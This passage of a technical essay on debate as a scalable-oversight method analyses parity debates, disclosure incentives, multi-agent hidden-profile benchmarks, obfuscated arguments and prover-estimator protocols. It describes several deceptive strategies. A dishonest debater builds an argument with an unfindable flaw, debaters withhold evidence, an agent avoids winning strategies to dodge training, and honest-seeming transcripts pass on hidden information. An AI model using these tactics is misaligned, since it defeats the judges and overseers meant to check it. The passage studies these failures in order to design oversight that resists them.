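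A therefore does better to stay silent. B can't change the judge's estimate with one bit either, so it ends at 1/2, even though two short messages would have given her the answer. Longer debates have the same problem, because whoever reveals a bit first lets the other side decide whether the judge sees the answer.

### Reading silence

A more careful judge might ask why B said nothing. If she knows that B holds a bit and can prove its value, she can infer from B's silence that the bits differ, because B would have revealed its bit if they matched. Once A has revealed its bit, she always reaches the right answer, and A gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half.

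A's average is now 1/2, the same as if both debaters stay silent. No other strategy would do better on average, because A can't predictably shift the beliefs of a judge who reasons correctly. A therefore no longer has a reason to hide the bit, though it still has no reason to reveal it.

Small imperfections can then lead A to stay silent. If B's silence makes the judge only 90% sure that the bits differ, A averages 0.45 from revealing, rather than 1/2. The judge is sometimes right to be less than certain. If there is a 20% chance that B has no proof of its bit, B's silence should make her only 83% sure. A's average from revealing then stays at 1/2, but the debate no longer always settles the question.

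Slightly biased bits help only if the judge is very good at inferring what a debater's silence means. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.51 and A holds a 0, so A believes there is a 51% chance that the bits differ. With a perfect judge, A gains about 0.01 by revealing the bit. That judge would also learn something if A said nothing, since A would have revealed a 0. But if the judge infers nothing from A's silence, A can expect about 1/2 by saying nothing. A then gains from revealing only if B's silence leaves the judge more than about 98% sure that the bits differ.

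### Paying both debaters for accuracy

Suppose the overseer instead gives each debater a reward equal to the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer. Once A has revealed its bit, B does best to reveal the other, whichever side it helps. Both then receive 1, so A has a clear reason to reveal its bit.

| A's average payment | Both stay silent | A reveals, judge ignores silence | A reveals, judge reads silence correctly |
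|---|---|---|---|
| For winning | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| For accuracy | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Speaking in turn matters here. If the debaters chose at the same time, neither would gain by revealing its bit while the other stayed silent, so both could stay silent even though both would prefer that both reveal.

Rewarding accuracy also requires someone to find out the correct answer. The overseer could train the debaters on questions with known answers and hope that they behave the same way on others. She could also reward them for making the judge confident. That would work when the only evidence is provable bits, but with ordinary arguments it would give both debaters a reason to make the judge confident in something false. Debate is supposed to prevent this by giving one side a reason to object.

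### What interested parties must know

Economists have studied related problems since the 1980s. In their models of disclosure, interested parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and a decision-maker tries to learn the truth from what they show her.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between parties with a stake in the decision brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision-maker may not need competition if she reasons well about strategy and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want. If she lacks these advantages, competition is generally not enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

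Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, reached a similar conclusion for parties who can prove only some of what they claim. If the decision-maker knows that the parties' preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is needed, because one of them will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

The judge may learn nothing from the two debaters, even though their interests are exactly opposed, because they know different things. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most work on disclosure by several parties, including that of Milgrom and Roberts and of Lipman and Seppi, assumes that all the informed parties have identical information. If A and B each held both bits, whichever was right could prove it, and the judge wouldn't need to interpret silence. When each holds one bit and B says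 nothing, A would like to correct the judge's estimate but has no more evidence to show her.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives a general condition that the two-bit debate violates. The paper compares parties who compete with parties who act together to maximise their joint payoff. Acting together never reveals more than competing, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party can always add enough information on its own to reach any more informative result that the group could produce. In particular, each party must be able to supply alone everything that they could supply together.

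In one of their examples, two companies each sell a drug that works well for a given consumer with probability 0.2. Half the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half do so only if they think it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can either say nothing or let every consumer find out whether its drug would work well for them. The table gives each company's share of consumers.

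| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 says nothing** | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company does better by saying nothing, whatever the other does, although both would sell more if both revealed. If each could also reveal how well its rival's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

In another example, all the parties would most like the public to know two facts, but would rather it knew neither than only one. If each party can reveal only one fact, they may all stay silent. Two debaters paid for accuracy would be in much the same position if they had to choose at the same time whether to reveal a bit of information, and revealing it had a small cost.

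The parties in this model have no private information when they choose what to reveal, so it isn't an exact model of debate. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that when parties speak in turn, one may keep quiet about something it would like people to know, because revealing it would prompt others to reveal more. Revealing A's bit wouldn't hurt A by itself, but B would use it to decide whether to reveal the other bit.

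### Small costs of speaking and hiding

Kartik and colleagues study parties whose evidence is independent once the answer is fixed. Any party may turn out to have no evidence, so a silent party may have nothing to reveal or may be hiding something. If revealing evidence takes no resources, each party reveals exactly what it would reveal if it were the only party.

A small cost of revealing evidence changes this. A party that is only just willing to reveal its evidence expects that, if it stays silent, the decision-maker will think worse of its case than the evidence warrants. But it also expects the other party's evidence, on average, to move her back towards the truth, so it can stay silent and avoid the cost. Adding a second party can therefore make the first reveal less. Kartik and colleagues show that the decision-maker may end up worse off than with one party, even if the two have opposite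 interests.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence is costly, so that adding a second party makes the first reveal more. One example of such a cost is the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury.

The two-bit debate doesn't fit their model, because the bits are not independent once the answer is fixed, but costs matter there too. If the judge reads silence correctly, A expects 1/2 whether it speaks or not. Any cost of speaking would therefore make it stay silent, and any penalty for hiding its bit would make it speak. But the overseer would have to find out that A had a bit to reveal to impose that penalty.

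### Measuring the difference between two debaters

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) tries to measure how much a debate could gain from differences in what two models know. Young compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which developers train a model using an AI's judgments based on written principles.

In Young's framework, each possible output is a point in a high-dimensional space, and training limits each model to a subspace of that space. The principles reward one fixed direction, given by the unit vector w. The best score A can reach alone, K_A, is the length of w's projection onto A's subspace. Young assumes that debate can combine all the directions available to either model, so the best score from debate is the length of w's projection onto the combined subspace.

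Let η be the length of the part of w that the combined subspace captures but A's subspace doesn't. If A is the better of the two models, then by Pythagoras' theorem debate improves the score by

√(K_A² + η²) − K_A

If K_A is 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only 0.006 and an η of 0.6 adds 0.2. Two models with the same subspace have an η of 0, so debate adds nothing. Young points out that this happens when both debaters use the same weights, a setup Irving and colleagues suggested.

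Young describes the difference between subspaces by the angles between them, and concludes that debate's advantage vanishes as models become more alike. This is true if w is spread evenly over the directions concerned, but not in general. Suppose w points straight up, B knows only the horizontal direction, and A knows only a direction 1° above horizontal. The two models are nearly identical, and alone B scores 0 and A scores 0.017. Together they can reach any direction in the plane, including straight up, so they score 1. As in the earlier example of the instrument with an offset, the answer comes from subtracting one model's knowledge from the other's.

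The same case contradicts Young's claim that if an overseer adds debaters in order of usefulness, each contributes no more than the one before. The first debater contributes 0.017 and the second contributes 0.983.

Young calls debate "essential" when η is much larger than K_A. If A is the better model, this can happen only if the combined models' squared score exceeds the sum of their separate squared scores. By Young's measure, then, debate has the most to offer when the debaters' knowledge is strongly complementary. The formula assumes that debate pools everything they know, so we can't use it to determine whether they would share that knowledge.

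### Shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge

Young distinguishes three regimes:

- In the shared regime, both models can already produce the best output, so debate adds nothing.
- In the one-sided regime, only one model has the private knowledge that the score rewards.
- In the compositional regime, the best output requires private knowledge from both.

The worked example of the one-sided regime doesn't fit the regime's description. Each model has one private direction, and w is split equally between the two. Each model scores 0.71 alone and they score 1 together, so both contribute. If one model did have everything that the score rewards, debate would have no advantage by Young's measure, which compares it with the better model alone. Debate might still help an overseer who didn't know which model was better. Young also argues that neither debater would withhold its knowledge, because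 a debater that did so would lose the debate, but doesn't specify payments that would imply this.

Young illustrates the compositional regime with a score equal to the smaller of two feature values. A's outputs can have only the first feature and B's only the second, so each scores 0 alone. If A proposes an output with the first feature and B adds the second, the result scores above 0. The example shows that a suitable protocol exists, but it gives B no reason to improve its opponent's proposal.

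Young also considers debates with several rounds. In each round, one model reveals its most useful private direction and the other incorporates it. Each useful revelation improves the second model's score, so the debate needs at most as many rounds as there are private directions. But when the answer is the parity of bits held by three or more agents, the first revelation improves no one's estimate.

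### When the reward for winning is too large

Young's main negative result concerns a game in which each of two models can either contribute its private knowledge or play strategically, which means arguing for its own position. The outcome has quality R if both contribute, P if neither does, and S if only one does, with R > P > S. Each model's payoff is the quality of the outcome, plus a bonus λ if it plays strategically. Model A chooses first, and model B sees A's choice.

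Both models contribute when λ is below R − P, and both play strategically when it is above. Suppose R is 1, P is 0.6 and S is 0, so the threshold is 0.4. With a bonus λ of 0.5, B would contribute if A did, since 1 is more than 0 + 0.5. But A's expected payoff is 1 from contributing and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 from playing strategically, so A doesn't contribute, and neither does B.

The bonus rewards a way of playing, so both models can earn it at once, whereas only one side can win a debate. Both models also benefit from a good result, unlike debaters rewarded only for winning. The game therefore describes partners with an incentive to compete, and its threshold doesn't carry over directly to debate.

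In the two-bit debate, suppose a share m of each debater's payment is for winning and the rest is for the judge's accuracy. If the bits differ and A has revealed its bit, B gets 1 − m by revealing its own, or 1/2 by staying silent if the judge ignores silence. B therefore reveals its bit if m is below 1/2, which gives A a reason to speak first. If m is above 1/2, both debaters stay silent. If the judge instead interprets silence correctly, A speaks as long as any part of the payment is for accuracy. The share of payment that can safely depend on winning is therefore determined by how well the judge interprets silence.

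### Hidden profiles

Young reports no experiments and says that no current work tests debate between models with different knowledge. The closest evidence comes from cooperative groups. Since 1985, psychologists have studied how such groups pool information, using tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold separately.

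In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted these tasks for language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to send people during an evacuation. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. The right choice is North Hill, which still has a driveway.

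Each agent also has one private fact. One knows that the water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a large fire is blocking the truck. Unlike a parity bit, each fact has some bearing on the choice by itself, but it matters more when combined with the other fact in its pair. For example, the high river matters much more to someone who knows about the dam.

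Li and colleagues first gave three tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. People did worse than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, so weaker individual reasoning doesn't explain the model's larger remaining gap.

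The full benchmark has 65 tasks. Three were written by hand, five came from earlier studies of people, and GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and they had no discussion. They then tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, running each task ten times per model.

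On average, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. Discussion made no difference for GPT-5 Nano. Better individual reasoning didn't reliably lead to better group decisions, and GPT-5 models did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. The models are from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

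### Why the groups failed

The agents had no competing interests, so they had no strategic reason to hide anything. But they didn't know that the others had different facts, and an agent has little reason to repeat what it thinks everyone has already read.

To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 of the tasks. In one version, each agent's first message automatically included everything it knew. In another, agents shared one or two important facts in each of two rounds and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They then summarised the evidence and voted.

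| Model | Ordinary discussion | All facts disclosed | Structured discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 92.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 98.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | not tested | 74.3% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them. The gains from structured discussion may be somewhat overstated, because ordinary discussion scored unusually low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on these tasks but 55.0% on the whole benchmark. Structured discussion still scored above 55.0%.

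Instructions alone helped less. In the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% with a prompt stating that agents had different information, and to 46.7% with a prompt to share everything. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, though with only three tasks these differences could be due to chance.

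Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, each group size had its own set of tasks, usually only five or seven, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

Li and colleagues also told some agents to take an adversarial stance. Including one such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Disagreement may help a group that settles too early but disrupt one that already shares its facts well. Unlike an instruction to disagree, a reward for winning would give agents a reason to hide facts that help the other side.

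### Later hidden-profile tests

Some later tests tell the agents that their information differs. *CollabSim* (2026) does this in a task where agents each read part of the available information and then choose between candidates. *BASIS* (2026) reuses the 65 HiddenBench tasks and adds a prompt asking agents to consider what the others may know or lack.

In a hiring task from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents hold private notes about two candidates. Every note is a positive finding of equal weight, and the better candidate has more of them. This question passes Ostrovsky's test by sums, because each agent could weight its vote by how many more of its own notes favour one candidate than the other. Each note an agent reveals also changes the count immediately. A group could therefore do very well on this task and still fail on a question where no fact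 is informative by itself.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that manages the discussion. After each message, the agents state how likely they think each option is. The controller then checks how uncertain they are, how much they disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group has become confident on little evidence. Based on this, it asks one agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. It sends the first two kinds of request to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and requests for new facts to the agent that has spoken least.

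Across 12 models, managed discussions led to more accurate answers than fixed or unstructured ones on tasks like those in HiddenBench. In some cases the groups did better than when every agent had all the facts, perhaps because managing the discussion directs attention to the relevant facts.

The method also guarantees, with a chosen probability, that each step comes close to the best available improvement in a measure of the discussion's progress. This measure rewards messages that reduce uncertainty or that support or rule out an option, rather than the accuracy of the final answer. The first of three parity bits would do neither. The controller might still collect all the bits, because one version of it requests new facts whenever recent messages have been uninformative. But the guarantee gives no reason to expect it to choose a request that brings out the first bit over one that brings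 out an irrelevant remark.

### What debaters knew in earlier experiments

The main debate experiments split information between the debaters and the judge rather than among the debaters. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates without full access to information did not make judges more accurate in early tests on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Later experiments had more success by giving both debaters the same text and hiding it from the judge.

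These experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the study with human consultants, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote a passage that the other side left out, but only if both have read the same text. A has not seen B's bit, so it cannot reveal the bit when B keeps it hidden.

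In other experiments, the judge sees the whole question, and the debaters' only advantage is greater ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge sees both the problem and a proposed answer, and debate adds a critic's argument. These experiments test whether argument helps a judge evaluate material she can already see.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative format in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models, the cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreed answer. The two-bit debate also depends on the judge's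 skill, since only a judge who can interpret silence learns anything when a debater withholds its bit.

HiddenBench could be adapted to test debate between agents who know different things. Each debater would get half of the private facts and argue for a different option, and the judge would see only the shared facts. Experimenters could reward some pairs for winning and others for the judge's accuracy. If the pairs rewarded for accuracy revealed more, the reward for winning would explain at least part of the withholding. If both groups withheld the same facts, the more likely cause would be that agents don't realise others lack what they know, as Li and colleagues found in cooperative groups.

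## What can debate recover when the judge can check only a small part?

Two debaters who have seen the same evidence cannot get new evidence from each other. They still have to convince a judge who can check only a tiny part of what supports the answer.

### One step of a very long computation

Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. If only one debater speaks, the judge can settle questions that have short, checkable proofs. If the other can reply, the first needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply, and each further turn adds another requirement of this kind. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the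 class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

A short debate can let a judge check the result of a long computation. For example, a program with 100 bits of memory could run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeated itself. Debater A states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one half of the run contains a mistake, and debater B says which. A then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. If A was honest throughout, every step that B could pick is correct.

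The method works only for programs without randomness. The judge must also be able to look up the fact that would settle the debate. As Irving and colleagues point out, two agents can't usefully debate a coin flip if nobody reveals the coin.

### The parity of a million bits

Suppose both debaters have read a million bits, and the judge wants to know whether the number of 1s is odd. The debaters can repeatedly halve the block, as they halved the list in Shah's example. Each time, A gives the parity of both halves, and the judge checks that they combine to give the parity of the block being split. After about 20 halvings, only one bit is left, and the judge can look it up.

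Here is the same debate with the eight bits 10110010. They contain four 1s, so the parity is 0, but A falsely says it is 1.

| Disputed block | True parity | A's claim | A's claims for the two halves | Half that B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | second |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | second |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | second |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none | the judge looks and sees 0 |

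Whenever A's claim about a block is wrong, exactly one of its claims about the two halves is also wrong, so B always knows which to dispute. The judge looks at only one bit, which alone gives her no information about the parity. She can rely on A's claim about the whole block because B would have exposed it if it were false. In the market-making version with hidden coins, by contrast, the judge learned nothing about the parity until she had seen every coin.

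Debate can help a judge who learns only from the evidence shown, provided each piece is a clue to the answer. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The same judge would do badly if asked whether the number of dark pixels was odd. If each pixel were independently as likely to be dark as light, seeing six of them would give the judge no information about the answer.

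In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must read. In their protocol, A writes down the result of every step in the computation, and B points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. Computing the parity of a million bits takes 999,999 steps, so the judge reads 20 bits to identify B's step and three more to check it. Any question whose answer can depend on each of a million bits requires the judge to read at least 20, so the 23 bits for parity are close to the minimum. The number of bits also grows slowly as the computation gets longer, and a computation with a trillion steps would need 43.

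The XOR function is therefore easy for debaters who know all the bits. Markets get stuck on it because each trader knows only some of them. A debate would have the same trouble if B hadn't read the bits, because B would have to guess at each halving and would find A's false bit about one time in a million.

### When each step might be wrong

Debaters and judges are often unsure about individual steps. Suppose each of k subclaims has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others. Score a subclaim +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so that its average score is 1 − 2e. The parity comes out right when an even number of subclaims are wrong, which is when the scores multiply to +1. The average of that product is (1 − 2e)^k, so the parity is right with probability

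(1 + (1 − 2e)^k) / 2

With 100 subclaims and a 1% error rate on each, the probability of getting the parity right is about 57%, as in the earlier example of the misread coins. To raise it to 90%, the error rate would have to be about 0.1%.

Arguments about cause and effect can have this form. If a policy affects an outcome through a chain of ten links, each of which either raises or lowers the next quantity, the policy lowers the outcome when an odd number of links are lowering ones and raises it otherwise. Someone who is 95% sure of each link should be only 67% sure of the direction of the overall effect.

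A majority can be much more robust. Suppose the answer is yes if most of 99 subclaims are true, and 66 of them are. With the same 1% error rate, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. This depends on the margin, however, and if only 50 of the 99 were true, the majority would be wrong 27% of the time.

Dependent errors can be worse than independent ones. Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each subclaim is still 99% likely to be right, but their parity is certain to be wrong, and a conclusion that needs all 100 to be true is certain to fail. A dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose.

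### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They give a recipe for such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement S that is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "S" and "if S, then F". If S is true, the second claim is false, and if S is false, the first is. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, with a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

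A long honest argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one whose mistake nobody can find. In both cases, one debater says every step holds, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. Two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

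Letting the debaters share everything they know wouldn't help, because neither knows where the flaw is. The PSPACE result avoids the problem only by assuming that debaters can compute anything. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. They make an exception for arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws, since random checks would find one of those flaws.

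Barnes and Christiano doubt that many important decisions rest on arguments this small or robust. An expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence even if the expert can't turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by having A write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. B then looks for a wrong step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. In their motivating example, a developer could train a model to draft contracts by showing human raters only a few sentences from each contract.

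Parity is still easy under these rules. A writes down the running parity after each of the million bits, B finds the first wrong entry, and the judge checks that one bit against the entries just before and after it. If each bit stands for a human judgement, both debaters have to predict a million judgements, but a person has to make only one.

This works only if the debaters can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that a person could judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version the AI itself could judge is short. The debaters then have to go back to expanding only part of the argument, and the judge can miss flaws in the rest.

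### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. The first debater, the prover, still breaks claims into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover receives a small payment if it matches the prover's answer.
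2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A trusted random draw picks one of these combinations, and an agreed rule works out whether the claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
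5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover that said 90% was too high gains 0.3 of that round's stake on average.

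Now suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the claim is false, which is what the estimator said at the start, so the prover gains nothing in that round. The estimator has now given every subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says this is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator wins without having to find the false subclaim.

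Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that performs this well against it, on average over the questions, without needing much more computing power than the prover. But the estimator's size grows as 2^(3q) with the number q of subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its errors against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it.

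### Why parity is unstable

A dishonest estimator can also exploit small errors against an honest prover. Suppose the claim is that a list of ten statements contains an odd number of true ones. The claim is correct, but the estimator gives it a probability of 0. The estimator can stay consistent by assigning probabilities as if exactly one of the ten correct answers were flipped, with each equally likely to be the flipped one. The prover knows all ten answers, but whichever statement it picks, the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. The next round's stake would have to be ten times as large to offset what the estimator gained by lying at the start.

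Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's arguments to be stable. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are correlated. In their example, two thirds of studies say that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Reversing it would require a sixth of all the studies to change, which is a quarter of those in favour. If each study is wrong with probability at most ε, this happens with probability at most 4ε, so ρ is 4.

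The paper doesn't discuss parity, but its definition of ρ implies that the parity of q subclaims has a ρ of q, the highest possible value, because changing any one subclaim reverses the parity. The table compares four ways in which 99 subclaims could determine a conclusion. The last column, ρ³, is roughly how many random checks it takes to find a flaw when each subclaim splits the same way over three levels.

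| The conclusion depends on | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim has a 1% chance of error | Checks over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| a majority, with 66 in favour | 3.9 | 3.9% | about 60 |
| a majority, with 50 in favour | 50 | 50% | 125,000 |
| all 99 being true, as they are | 99 | 99% | 970,299 |
| the parity of the 99 | 99 | 99% | 970,299 |

A conclusion that needs every subclaim to be true is this fragile only when all of them are true. If any subclaim is false, ρ falls to 1. Parity is equally fragile whatever the answers are.

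Splitting the block differently doesn't reduce the number of random checks needed for the parity of a million bits. Twenty halvings take 2²⁰ checks and six ten-way splits take 10⁶, so random checking saves nothing over reading every bit. But a debater who knew all the bits could find the false one in 20 steps.

If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. An overseer who asked about the parity of many uncertain judgements would therefore not learn the answer, but a dishonest prover couldn't gain by giving a false one.

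The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The definition here comes from a corrected version dated July 2026.

### A simpler protocol and a limit

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems without an estimator. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater either shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, in which case the first loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round, giving more weight to those the conclusion depends on more.

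Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the published papers on a topic support a claim, when fewer than half do. By the same arithmetic as in the drug example, a random pick from the papers it counts as supporters has at least a one in four chance of landing on a lie. In general, if the claim in one round is false, the claim picked for the next round is also false with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds the chance of still being on a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, so somewhat more than ρ^d repetitions are very likely to expose the lie. The second debater doesn't need to know where the lie is. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers every individual question instead of an average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

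Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't look inside the process that produces them. Even with an honest second debater helping, the judge and that debater together need on the order of ρ^d judgements, counting the debater's predictions of what a person would say. So when parity depends on separate human judgements, better debate rules can't remove this requirement. Debaters could still predict a million judgements and write them all out. The limit matters when even the debaters can't go through the whole argument.

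Li and colleagues defend the restriction to stable arguments by saying that people should distrust any conclusion that rests on many uncertain judgements and changes if one of them is wrong. The figures for parity support this argument. But mathematical proofs and many computer programs depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. The same approach would work for parity whenever a program can read the bits.

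*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, its protocols work when errors in a small fraction of the human judgements don't change the computation's result, or when the judgements have a special algebraic structure. Parity doesn't meet the first condition, because changing a single judgement changes the result.

Robust problems may also be the ones where a judge needs the least help. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a protocol in which the judge can return the prover to a saved state. Its test questions are majority votes over partial views of handwritten digits, chosen so that the majorities are robust. The paper acknowledges that the judge could have estimated each majority without a prover by sampling about as many views as the protocol uses. Recursive protocols help more when each subclaim is too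 large for the judge to check.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for the research agent described at the start. A developer would have to support four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives mostly correct answers.
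- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster in that setting.

The second claim depends on stability. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every branch. Training can only bring the debaters close to perfect play, so debate can at best reproduce a slightly disturbed version of that process. The developer must therefore show that slight disturbances rarely change the answer, but Buhl and colleagues leave the space for this evidence blank.

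They also assume a debate protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, human judges without large systematic errors, and evidence that the agent isn't avoiding winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Among other possible failures, they note that a prover could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, which prover-estimator debate wouldn't catch. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

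Two replies raise problems that a better protocol wouldn't solve. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can answer honestly and still use the transcript to pass on information they shouldn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

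Prover-estimator debate was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch. The corrected theorem and the protocol of Li and colleagues now give the second claim a firmer mathematical basis, but only for questions with stable arguments. Neither shows how many of a research agent's questions have such arguments. There may well be a stable argument about whether most studies support a finding. There probably won't be one about whether a long chain of effects ends in an increase or a decrease, unless the agent can find independent evidence about the overall effect.

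## Which changes of design recover complementary knowledge, and at what cost?

When agents hold different parts of an answer, an overseer can help them put the parts together by changing what they trade, what they tell one another or what she pays them for.

### Trading more contracts

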